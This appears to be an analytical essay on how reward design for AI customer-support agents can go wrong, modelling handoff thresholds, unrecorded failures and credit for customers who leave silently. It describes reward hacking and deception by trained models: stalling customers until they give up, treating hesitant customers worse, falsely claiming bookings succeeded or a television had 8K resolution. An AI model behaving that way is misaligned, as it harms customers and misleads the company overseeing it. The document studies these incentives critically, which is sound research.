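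*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) shows why volume matters, using a model of a call-centre worker who earns 100 points for each problem solved and always has another customer waiting. The first attempt takes 10 units of time and works half the time. If it fails, the worker can transfer the customer or make a second attempt, which takes 30 units and always works. Always transferring earns an average of 50 points per 10 units, or 5 per unit. Always making the second attempt earns an average of 100 points per 25 units, or 4 per unit. The worker does better by transferring, even though a transfer earns nothing, because it frees time for the next customer. A charge of 10 points per transfer lowers the rate for transferring to 4.5 per unit, and a charge above 20 points makes the second attempt the better choice.

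Hathaway and colleagues tested versions of this game on 273 people recruited online, who played for small sums of money. In the version just described, the average transfer rate was 68 percent without a charge and 55 percent with a charge of 10 points. Part of that drop is a sensible response to lower pay. But after controlling for how much players gained or lost by transferring, they estimated that the charge still reduced transfers by 14.4 percentage points when the two choices paid the same. The effect seemed to be smaller when the better choice was clearer, with a gap of only two percentage points in one such comparison.

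They also report that a US bank introduced a scorecard linking employees' bonuses and shifts partly to their transfers. The median transfer rate for calls about access to online banking fell from 13.6 percent in the six months before to 8.9 percent in the six months after. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the scorecard also covered other things, such as customer satisfaction. The bank also wanted the scorecard to encourage quick transfers of long problems, not just to prevent transfers.

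There is no obvious reason for reinforcement learning to reproduce the players' excessive aversion to a charge, since the algorithm only adds up the rewards. But unlike a human worker, an AI support agent can talk to many customers at once, so spending another ten minutes with one of them doesn't reduce its total reward unless there is a penalty for delay. A volume bonus like the one Shumsky and Pinker propose would therefore do little to discourage it from holding on to a customer.

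The gatekeeper model by Dada and colleagues includes this difference. It gives almost no weight to the chatbot's time, so the chatbot makes every attempt its developers have programmed before it transfers the customer. The simplified reward has the same effect when the agent can still hand off after a failed fix, since trying first earns pr − (1 − p)c, which is more than the −c for handing off immediately whenever p is above zero. The threshold of 0.6 therefore applies only when the agent can't hand off after trying a fix. When it can, the customer may have to go through several unpromising attempts first, even if c is small.

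In the model, the chatbot has to transfer the customer to a human expert when its last attempt fails. A learned policy needn't include that rule. Without it, after the last failed attempt, p is zero and the agent chooses between −c for handing her over and −F for leaving her problem unsolved. With F = 4, it hands her over if c = 1, but gets a higher reward by leaving the problem unsolved if c = 5. The model also avoids the missing credit for problems the expert solves, since the firm earns the same revenue whether the chatbot or the expert solves them, minus the expert's cost if there was a transfer.

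*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper listed by the business school INSEAD, argues that giving an algorithm the authority to route customers eliminates the distortion caused by human gatekeepers' own incentives. However, the firm loses the contextual cues that people pick up in conversation. That seems right for an algorithm that minimises the firm's actual costs. An agent trained on the wrong reward brings the distortion back, although the company can inspect and change a reward more easily than an employee's private motives.

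### Whether language models follow stated costs

The thresholds describe what would earn the most reward, but a language model might not behave that way. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models from four families on predictions that could be checked against people's recorded decisions. For example, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model then decided whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

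Most tests included a hint about how reliable a prediction was likely to be, such as that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint gave the model an estimate of p, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. When no costs were stated, this was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini, 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, and above 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to escalate even very reliable predictions. Companies that train support agents with the same reward may therefore start from models that differ greatly in how readily they escalate.

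The researchers then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75 percent the correct threshold. They also tried extended reasoning, in which a model works through the problem at greater length before answering. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, so they compared its minimal and medium settings. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the correct threshold.

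| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no stated costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and stated costs | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In their summary, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write that stating the costs has no effect without extended reasoning. That fits Qwen3.5-9B but not GPT-5-mini, which improved by 11 points when given the costs alone. With extended reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but also escalated less, so its decisions about when to escalate were no better. Both models did best when given both the costs and extended reasoning.

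Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the correct decision in nearly every test, including on the film task, which the training had left out. Without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure mattered most, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

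These results show that a language model can learn to apply a cost threshold very reliably when it has the costs and a good estimate of p. But the model was trained on worked examples instead of rewards and tested on single yes-or-no predictions, so the results are only indirect evidence about a support agent that learns from whole conversations. Applying the threshold reliably also doesn't protect customers if the costs are wrong. In the running example, the correct ratio of error cost to handoff cost is 5 to 1, but the reward with c = 1 implies 5 to 2. A model that follows the second ratio perfectly will wrongly keep every customer whose p is between 0.6 and 0.8.

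### Misjudged chances and thresholds nobody computes

A support agent gets no hint about p, and language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' self-estimates from how often they escalated without the hint. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66 percent). A constant error shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the agent with c = 1 overestimates p by 0.1, it starts keeping customers at a true p of 0.5. If it underestimates p by 0.2, it keeps them only when the true p is above 0.8, which happens to be the correct threshold.

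Shaikh argues that accurate estimates of success matter more than a cleverer rule for escalating, and that the biggest problem is an agent that is confidently wrong. That is plausible when the costs in the rule are right, but with a distorted reward, better estimates can lead to worse decisions. Correcting the agent that underestimates p by 0.2 would make it start wrongly keeping customers whose p is between 0.6 and 0.8. And if c is larger than F, the estimate doesn't matter, because keeping the customer earns more reward at every value of p.

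Overconfidence can also persist if the agent never finds out that it was wrong. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether an answer was correct only if it sends the question to an expert. If its early estimates are too optimistic, it stops sending questions of that kind and never gets the evidence that would correct them. Training can correct the mistake when the company records every failure. An agent with c = 1 that keeps customers at p = 0.5 earns −1.5 on average, compared with −1 for handing off, so training should push it towards handoffs. Unrecorded failures would weaken that correction.

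A language model can learn to follow the threshold (F − c)/(F + r) without calculating it during a chat. Suppose GRPO training samples many attempts at a type of problem that the agent solves 70 percent of the time. The kept conversations earn −0.5 on average and the handoffs earn −1, so handoffs score below the group's average and become less probable. For a type that it solves half the time, kept conversations earn −1.5 on average, and handoffs become more probable. Across many types of problem, the policy can end up tending to hand off those with a solve rate below about 0.6 and keep the rest, without representing that number. The division needn't be neat. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, every model escalated less as accuracy rose overall, but several escalated more again at some higher accuracies.

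Training can also separate only cases that look different in the transcript. Suppose double charges come in two equally common kinds that look the same in the chat. The agent fixes one kind 95 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. The average is 65 percent, so with c = 1 training favours keeping all of these customers, including those the agent will probably fail. A request for a person could help tell the two kinds apart. If only customers with the harder kind asked for one, p after a request would be 0.35, and a handoff would earn −1 compared with −2.25 for keeping the customer. With the same reward, the agent would then learn to hand over double-charge customers who ask for a person, even though it had learned to keep double-charge customers in general.

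## When the harm of a failed conversation is never recorded

The threshold of 0.6 depends on the company recording every failure. But a company learns that a problem is still unsolved only if it can connect a later event to the conversation, such as the customer reopening the chat or giving it a low rating. If the customer with the double charge gives up, the agent's reward does not reflect her loss.

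### The threshold with missing records

Let q be the recording probability, the chance that the company later records an unsolved case against the agent. Assume that an unrecorded failure scores zero. (Some metrics count it as a success, but the effect of missing records is easier to see without that extra credit.) A failure then costs the agent qF on average instead of F, so keeping the customer earns

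pr − (1 − p)qF.

This is more than the −c for a handoff when

p > (qF − c)/(qF + r).

With r = 1, F = 4 and c = 1, the threshold falls quickly as more records go missing. The last column of the table keeps the earlier assumptions about the value of a solution, the harm of a failure and the cost of an employee's time.

| Recording probability q | Average penalty for a failure (qF) | Agent keeps customers when p is above | Average loss per conversation |
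|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |

At q = 0.25, a failure lowers the agent's reward no more on average than a handoff does. In general, the agent never gains by handing off when qF ≤ c. That condition doesn't include the true harm, H, so the agent's best choice would be the same whether the customer lost an overdraft fee or her house, unless the company changed F, c or q.

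With complete records, keeping a customer whose mortgage dispute the agent has a 10 percent chance of solving earns −3.5. At q = 0.25, it earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, which is better than the −1 for a handoff. Keeping the customer earns more than a handoff once q falls below about 0.31, even though the dispute, the agent's ability and the handoff penalty are unchanged.

Missing records distort the decision even without a handoff penalty, though less severely. With c = 0, the threshold drops from 0.8 at q = 1 to 0.5 at q = 0.25. It reaches zero only if the company records no failures at all, so the agent still hands over customers it has no chance of helping. The agent keeps those customers only when handoffs are also penalized.

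### How companies lose track of failures

Suppose the agent tells the customer that the second charge will drop off within five days, and it doesn't. She might phone instead of returning to the chat. Intercom's correction for returning customers wouldn't catch that. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked on Intercom's user forum whether anyone had measured how often it happens. Nobody in the thread gave a rate. One user who had audited Fin's resolutions, at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. Some of those customers had come back through another channel and immediately escalated. The auditor mostly blamed the customers for not following good advice.

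A handful in 2,000 is somewhat reassuring, but this is one person's account. An auditor who only reads transcripts also can't identify a customer whose chat ended calmly but whose charge never dropped off.

She might also come back too late. If the company counts repeat contacts for seven days and she notices the charge on her next monthly statement, her return won't be counted. A survey could catch the failure sooner, but most customers don't answer surveys, and those who do usually answer before they know how things turned out.

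A transcript alone reveals little about what happened after the conversation. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI for advice on buying something. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant after the advice, and in the other 18 the follow-up didn't reveal whether the user bought anything. According to the study, this doesn't mean the conversion rate was zero. A support company would likewise be wrong to treat an absence of complaints as a failure rate of zero.

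Records can also be wrong when the customer leaves happy. A later contributor to the Intercom thread pointed out that a customer may be satisfied when Fin says a refund is on its way, whether or not the refund went through. The company would have to compare the conversation with its payment records to know whether it did.

A customer may have no reason to contact support again after a loss that can't be undone. Once she has missed the deadline for disputing a charge, another chat won't bring the money back. If she loses a mortgage because her credit report was frozen, that may appear in the lender's files but not in the credit bureau's support logs. Permanent harm may therefore be less likely to lead to a repeat contact than a small problem the company can still fix.

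After a failed conversation, a customer may leave the company altogether. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018) distinguishes overt churn, in which customers formally end the relationship, from silent churn, in which they just ignore the company afterward. Even a formal cancellation affects the agent's reward only if the company traces it back to the conversation.

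Better evidence exists on how often companies misread silence, although it concerns customers waiting for human employees. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies people who write a message, give up waiting and leave without closing the chat. When an employee answers, the log looks much like that of a customer who read the answer and didn't reply. Across 17 companies, these ambiguous conversations made up 3 to 70 percent of the total, averaging 22 percent. At one company, the researchers used a model to read the text and classified about half of the ambiguous conversations as abandoned. Silent departures accounted for 71.3 percent of all abandonment there.

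As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts the ambiguous customers as served, which inflates its measures of quality. They also cite an estimate that 17 percent of callers abandon automated telephone menus, and there too the company can't directly tell whether a caller got what she needed. Neither finding is an estimate of q for an AI support agent, but both suggest that ordinary logs miss many customers who leave unhappy.

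Moderate assumptions can produce a low q. If half of the customers with unsolved problems contact the company again, and half of those do so in the same channel within the window, q is 0.25. In the running example, that is low enough for the agent to keep every customer.

### Which customers go unrecorded

Returning to complain takes time, confidence and often a good command of the language. A customer who works shifts, can't stay on hold or finds writing difficult is probably less likely to try again. If so, q differs between customers, and an agent that can distinguish them by their messages can earn more reward by treating them differently.

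Suppose two customers have the same problem and would benefit equally from a human employee. The agent has a 40 percent chance of solving the problem for either of them. The first customer keeps records and threatens to call her bank, and the company would record a failure with probability 0.8. The second writes short, hesitant messages, and the company would record a failure with probability 0.2. Keeping the first customer earns the agent 0.4 − 0.6 × 3.2 = −1.52, while keeping the second earns it 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.08, so the agent does better by handing her over and keeping him.

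If the agent couldn't tell the two kinds of customer apart and they were equally common, the average q would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 0.33. The agent would keep both, since 0.4 is above that threshold. Telling them apart helps the first customer and changes nothing for the second. It also makes the problem harder to notice, because the customers most likely to complain get better service.

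Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that language models can learn this kind of discrimination. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist, and some approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

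The experiment made the vulnerable users fairly easy to distinguish, because the researchers had another model write backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These users also gave misleading approval, whereas the hesitant customer gives no feedback at all. The result therefore shows that a model can learn through training to pick out a small group whose feedback differs, but not which support customers go unrecorded or whether an agent could identify them from their messages.

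Customers may persist when a lot is at stake and let small problems go, in which case the unrecorded failures would be mostly the least harmful ones. This is plausible among people with similar means, but someone whose rent is due tonight has a lot at stake and may still have no time for a third attempt. No study cited here measures the net effect of these two tendencies in customer support.

### Conduct that only looks successful

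In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of an AI's conduct and training favours what they prefer. In their model, the evaluators see only part of what happened and rely on their beliefs about the rest. Training then maximises how good the conduct looks to them, J_obs, instead of its true value, J.

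Conduct can look better than it is (overestimation error) or worse than it is (underestimation error). A policy's apparent performance, J_obs, minus its true performance, J, equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best each fall short by the other measure, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second. Its J_obs minus J is therefore larger, so it must have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

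Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the policy scores better while increasing the overestimate. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value to correct an underestimate. They prove that at least one must occur if the same events always produce the same observations. In their wider model, they also assume that evaluators choose between samples in a simple, consistent way. The argument about the gap itself holds whether the score comes from people or from a company's records.

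One example in the paper is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent skipped a step or hid a failure. When the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, hiding errors earns the best score. In a small experiment, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and logging them at exactly the point the theory predicted.

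In the support example, for a problem with p = 0.4 and q = 0.25, keeping the customer would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2 if every failure counted. With the missing records, it appears to be worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. A handoff is worth −1 either way, so keeping the customer looks better than a handoff but is worse, because its value is overestimated by 1.8. By the paper's definition this is deceptive inflation, even if everything the agent tells the customer is true. "Deceptive" is a strong word here, since the agent need only benefit from a gap in the records.

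If an agent can keep harm from being recorded, reward training gives it an incentive to do so. Williams and colleagues also trained their model to help users book tickets with a booking tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book, for example by asking for more information, which closely resembles stalling. The conversations were short and simulated, but a customer whose refund never went through is in a similar position, because they can't see the company's payment system.

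Overjustification could arise if a company gave no credit for a solution unless the customer confirmed it. The agent might then waste her time by repeatedly asking her to confirm that everything was fine. But unrecorded failures make the agent's performance look better than it was, so inflation is the greater concern.

A company that knows its records are incomplete could try to account for the gaps in training. Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four tiny settings where standard training failed to find the best policy. Accounting for what the evaluator couldn't see produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. But different sets of true values can sometimes produce the same feedback, and then no algorithm can tell from the feedback alone which set is right. Similarly, if support customers who got their money back and those who gave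 up left identical records, collecting more of those records wouldn't reveal how many had given up.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Customers' ratings could fill some of the gaps, but they depend on what customers know at the time. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings customers gave after seeing a simulated consequence.

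In the main setting, a chatbot advised shoppers on three products, such as televisions. It could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, who needed a particular feature, questioned the chatbot and then bought one product or none. In the immediate condition, the simulated shopper compared the chatbot's service right after this decision. In the hindsight condition, the shopper first found out whether the product had the required feature.

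The researchers scored the real outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. They put satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 as well. The results for Llama-2-7b, trained with a common reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation, were:

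| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the simulated consequence | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the real outcome got worse. It learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. Hindsight training led to lower ratings but better purchases. The pattern also held in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

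Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of another model, Llama-3-8b, on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
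| Real outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A survey of these customers at the end of the chat would have shown almost no difference between a chatbot that usually helped them and one that often misled them. This result is the most relevant to support agents, which also make promises that customers can't check immediately.

The comparison is limited because the participants were following assigned shopping requirements, not trying to recover their own money, and the chatbots could not hand off conversations. The real outcome also depended on a single purchase, whereas a support problem can take weeks and involve several companies. Liang and colleagues say that more complex processes would need a more adaptive simulation.

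### What Alibaba's experiment could measure

The Alibaba experiment tracked both ratings and repeat contacts in a large, live customer service operation. The company randomly selected 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform, Taobao, and assigned 302 to supervise an AI agent and 345 to a control group that handled every chat without it. The comparison covered the first two weeks of August 2024, when neither group used the agent, and the rest of the month, when only the first group did.

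Only 5.8 percent of the experiment's 680,676 chats were of the standardised kind that the AI could handle. In those chats, customers of the supervising workers gave ratings 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale than customers of the control group. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been chance in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* concludes that the AI had limited effects on repeat contacts, which is fair, but the results don't rule out a small increase.

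The researchers also matched 11,069 AI-started chats to similar chats that control workers handled throughout. The changes in the table are relative to the matched control chats.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found the problem was beyond the AI, and an employee took over | 44.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
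| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt, and an employee took over | 8.6% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Employee took over on their own initiative | 12.3% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| AI finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

Repeat contact is a fairly good measure here. It counts anyone who contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days, so customers stay in the figures even if they open a new chat. The average rate was 43 percent, so Taobao's customers often come back. Some may have had a question about a solution that was already working, so a repeat contact isn't necessarily a failure.

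It misses anyone who returned after a week, went to the seller or their bank instead, or gave up. Ratings cover only 17 percent of chats. The response rate was similar for the treated and control workers, but that comparison covers all their chats, and the AI handled only a small share. In the matched comparison for frustrated customers, about 23 percent of chats had a rating, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the other three comparisons. Frustrated customers may be more likely to leave a rating than those who quietly give up, although the published totals combine the AI's chats with the human ones. The estimates for the two smaller groups of handoffs each use fewer than 450 ratings.

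The last row is the hardest to interpret. The study attributes the low ratings to the AI's communication style because these customers didn't return more often. But the same figures could arise if the AI solved fewer problems and more of the disappointed customers gave up.

Two services can have the same repeat contact rate even if one solves far fewer problems. Suppose customers return only when their problems are unsolved, and the company records every return within the window. If p is the share of problems solved and q is the share of customers with unsolved problems who return within the window, the repeat contact rate is (1 − p)q. If a service solves 70 percent of problems and 60 percent of the remaining customers return, its rate is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. If it solves 40 percent and 30 percent of the remaining customers return, its rate is 0.6 × 0.3, which is also 18 percent. There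 is no direct evidence that different return rates hid a difference in problems solved at Alibaba, and style is a reasonable explanation. But the repeat contact rate can't rule out that possibility unless customers were equally likely to return after an unsuccessful chat with the AI and with a human.

The table also has no separate row for handoffs that customers asked for. Some may be counted among the chats where the algorithm detected frustration, and others among the chats that employees took over themselves. The study doesn't describe training the agent with a handoff penalty either, so it is evidence about the measures a company could use in a reward but not about how that reward would affect the agent's behavior.

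### Whether ratings and reopened chats are good enough

A defender of these measures could reply that a reward can work with incomplete records as long as it penalizes failure enough. In the running example, recording three quarters of failures instead of all of them lowers the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.5. Most support problems may also be simple enough that few failures occur, as the Intercom user's audits suggest.

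That reply works if q is high, but ratings and reopened chats can't establish that it is. A low complaint rate could mean that the agent is good or that customers have stopped complaining. To estimate q, a company needs to know how many failures it missed, which requires other evidence, such as an audit of customers who never came back or a longer follow-up.

The company could instead assume that it misses many failures and raise the penalty for those it finds. If it records a quarter of them, setting F to 16 brings the average penalty back to 4 and the threshold back to 0.6. This correction is sensible when every customer's failure is equally likely to go unrecorded, but it works less well for the two customers with recording probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling F to 8 corrects for their average of 0.5, but the threshold becomes 0.73 for the persistent customer and only 0.23 for the hesitant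 one. With p = 0.4, the agent still does better by handing the persistent customer to a human and keeping the hesitant one.

Measures that work well before training may also become less reliable once the agent learns from them. A rating can be a decent guide to service when nobody is trying to raise it, but in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to earn them by misleading shoppers. A support agent rewarded for few reopened chats could improve its score by solving more problems or by making customers less likely to reopen a chat. For instance, it could tell a customer to wait ten days for a refund when the company stops counting reopened chats after seven.

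## When a customer who gives up counts as a success

So far, an unrecorded failure has scored zero. If a company builds a rule like Intercom's for assumed resolutions into the reward, an unrecorded failure can earn full credit as a success. The agent may then earn a higher reward if the customer with the double charge gives up than if it hands her over to a human.

### What a departure is worth

Suppose she has asked for a person and the agent has no way of refunding her, so p is zero. If it keeps her until she gives up, the company records the failure with probability q and the agent loses F. Otherwise, the company assumes the agent helped her, and it earns r. The average is the exit value,

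E = (1 − q)r − qF.

A handoff earns −c, so keeping her earns more when E is above −c. That happens when

q < (r + c)/(r + F).

In the running example, this is 0.4, up from 0.25 when silence scored zero. The agent now gains by keeping a customer it can't help unless the company records at least 40 percent of failures.

| Recording probability q | Exit value if silence scores 0 | Exit value if silence earns r |
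|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −1.6 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Below q = 0.2, the exit value is positive, so the agent earns more reward when the customer gives up than when it hands her over, even if handoffs carry no penalty. This was never the case when silence scored zero.

The credit also weakens the agent's incentive to solve problems. A solution earns r and a departure earns E, a difference of q(r + F). With complete records the difference is 5, but at q = 0.1 it is 0.5. If a proper refund takes a long procedure and a link to the help page takes one message, the agent gains little by choosing the procedure.

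### Stalling until she leaves

The agent can also delay the handoff and complete it only if she is still there. Let g be the chance that she leaves after one delaying turn, and t the reward lost per turn, for example through a penalty for long conversations. If the agent stalls once and then hands over, it earns

gE + (1 − g)(−c) − t.

This beats the −c for an immediate handoff when

g(E + c) > t.

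With q = 0.1, E is 0.5 and E + c is 1.5. If g is 0.2, each stalling turn gains 0.3 before its cost. After three turns, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of such customers are still waiting and 48.8 percent have gone. The average reward rises from −1 to 0.488 × 0.5 − 0.512 × 1 = −0.27, less at most 3t. (The average cost is 2.44t, because some customers leave before the third turn.)

| Stalling turns before the handoff | Customers who have left | Average reward before costs | Average reward with t = 0.1 |
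|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 48.8% | −0.27 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.01 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.34 | −0.11 |

If g and q never change, each turn is worth as much to the agent as the last one, so it gets the most reward by never handing over. Under the earlier assumptions about real harm, an immediate handoff is worth 0 and an unsolved case −4. Three stalling turns therefore harm each customer by 1.95 on average while raising the agent's reward by 0.73.

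This incentive differs from reluctance to hand off. A reluctant agent keeps a customer because it may still solve her problem, and it loses that chance if she leaves early. An agent that stalls benefits when she leaves, and it gains more from each delay when she is less patient. Stalling could already increase the agent's reward when silence scored zero, because an unrecorded departure avoids the handoff penalty. At q = 0.1, each turn of stalling gained 0.12, but that gain depended entirely on the penalty. With credit for silence, each turn still gains 0.1 when the penalty c is zero.

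Under Intercom's definition, a request for a person normally cancels the assumed resolution, which would keep many customers who give up on reaching one from counting as successes. But the definition makes an exception for customers who stop replying while Fin collects details before a handoff, which is almost exactly what happens when an agent stalls until the customer gives up.

### Who is stalled longest

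Stalling increases the agent's expected reward only when g is above t/(E + c), which is about 0.067 when q = 0.1 and t = 0.1. Suppose half of the customers have a 40 percent chance of leaving after each delay and the other half have a 5 percent chance. If the agent can tell them apart, it transfers the patient customers to a human immediately and stalls the impatient ones until they leave without reaching a human.

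If the agent can't tell patient customers from impatient ones, it stalls everyone at first. The impatient customers soon leave, which lowers the average g among those who remain. After seven turns the average is below 0.067, and the agent does better by handing over whoever is left. About 36 percent of the customers remain at that point, nearly all of them from the patient half. The patient customers therefore sit through the longest stalls, although most of them eventually reach a person.

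An agent might well find clues to a customer's patience in her messages. Castellanos and colleagues studied chat queues for human employees and found that customers who left silently had typically expressed urgency about resolving their problem. They suggest that companies could predict who is likely to leave silently and serve those customers only when employees are less busy. The aim is to stop employees wasting time on people who have already gone, though the researchers acknowledge that the policy may seem unfair to those still waiting. If a company also counted customers who left silently as served, its figures would improve as more of them gave up.

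The recording probability also matters. For the persistent customer from the previous section, with q = 0.8, the exit value is −3 and stalling is never worthwhile. For the hesitant customer, with q = 0.2, the exit value is 0, and if g is 0.2, each turn of stalling gains 0.2 before costs.

The agent is less likely to stall customers with easy problems. If it has a fix that works 80 percent of the time and can hand over when the fix fails, trying the fix earns at least 0.6, more than the 0.5 it gets when a customer leaves. The agent mainly stalls customers whose problems it can't solve, and those customers most need a person.

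### When stalling stops paying

Stalling a customer who will never give up can't raise the agent's reward, because g is zero and each extra turn only adds a penalty. Someone trying to unfreeze a credit report before a mortgage deadline may be close to this case. A large enough penalty per turn removes the incentive to stall any customer. In the running example, where g = 0.2, stalling no longer raises the reward once the penalty exceeds 0.3 per turn.

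Recorded complaints lower the exit value itself. At q = 0.4, E equals −c, and a departure is worth no more than a handoff, however impatient the customer is. Stalling may also make complaints more likely. Suppose q is 0.1 for a customer who leaves after the first delay and rises by 0.1 with each further delay. A departure is then worth 0.3 more than a handoff after the first delay, 0.2 more after the second, 0.1 more after the third and no more after the fourth. If each turn carries almost no penalty, the agent stalls three times and then hands over, which someone reading the transcripts might mistake for ordinary troubleshooting.

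### How patient customers are

The value of 0.2 for g is only an illustration, and the evidence on real customers' patience is mixed. Castellanos and colleagues estimated that customers of a US telecommunications company were willing to wait 81 minutes on average in a chat queue. Their model assumes that a customer is equally likely to leave in every minute of waiting, which implies that about 1.2 percent leave each minute. The agent would then have to delay customers for 18 minutes to reach g = 0.2. A two-minute stalling turn would gain only about 0.04, so even a small penalty per turn would outweigh the gain.

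Those customers had reasons to be patient. The company told them to carry on with their day while they waited, and many had used the service before and knew what to expect. They were also waiting for a human, and people may give a bot less time. Customers who wrote messages while in the queue were 2.83 times as patient as those who didn't, possibly because writing kept them occupied. If that holds for support agents, one that stalls by asking questions would drive customers away more slowly than one that leaves them with nothing to do.

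Customers appear much less patient in a survey that Parloa commissioned. Tangermann reports that more than half of the respondents would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. If half left within three minutes at a steady rate, about 21 percent of those remaining would leave each minute, close to g = 0.2 for a one-minute turn. But this is a vendor's survey of what people say they would do, so the match is no evidence that the illustrative value is right.

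No single g would fit all customers. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018), a study of call centres, treats a caller's chance of hanging up as dependent on how long they have waited, and notes that patience also varies across the day.

Companies can also misjudge how patient their customers are because their figures omit people who leave silently. At the telecommunications company, customers who visibly abandoned the queue had waited 7.3 minutes on average. When Castellanos and colleagues added those who had probably left silently, the average rose to 15.9 minutes, and the estimated share of customers who gave up rose from 5.1 to 17.7 percent.

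### When slower replies raised the resolution rate

Intercom wanted to know how much response time mattered, but it could only make its agent, Fin, slower, not faster (Tabacof, 2025, *Slower Feels Smarter?*). In a late 2024 experiment, it added delays of 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to 10 percent of conversations and left the rest unchanged.

The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Tabacof had expected more customers to drop off, which would raise assumed resolutions, and more to get annoyed, which would lower confirmed ones. Assumed resolutions did rise, but confirmed resolutions also seemed to rise, by 0.4 points at the longer delays. Negative feedback didn't increase, and satisfaction scores didn't clearly change. The team was surprised enough to run two more experiments, one on an older and much faster bot, and got similar results.

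Tabacof's best explanation is that the longer customers wait, the more the reply seems to come from a human or to have taken effort. In another experiment, showing customers detailed updates on Fin's "thinking" slightly reduced confirmed resolutions. Some people had also complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, which is independent research, similarly reports that brief delays can make a chatbot seem more thoughtful and useful.

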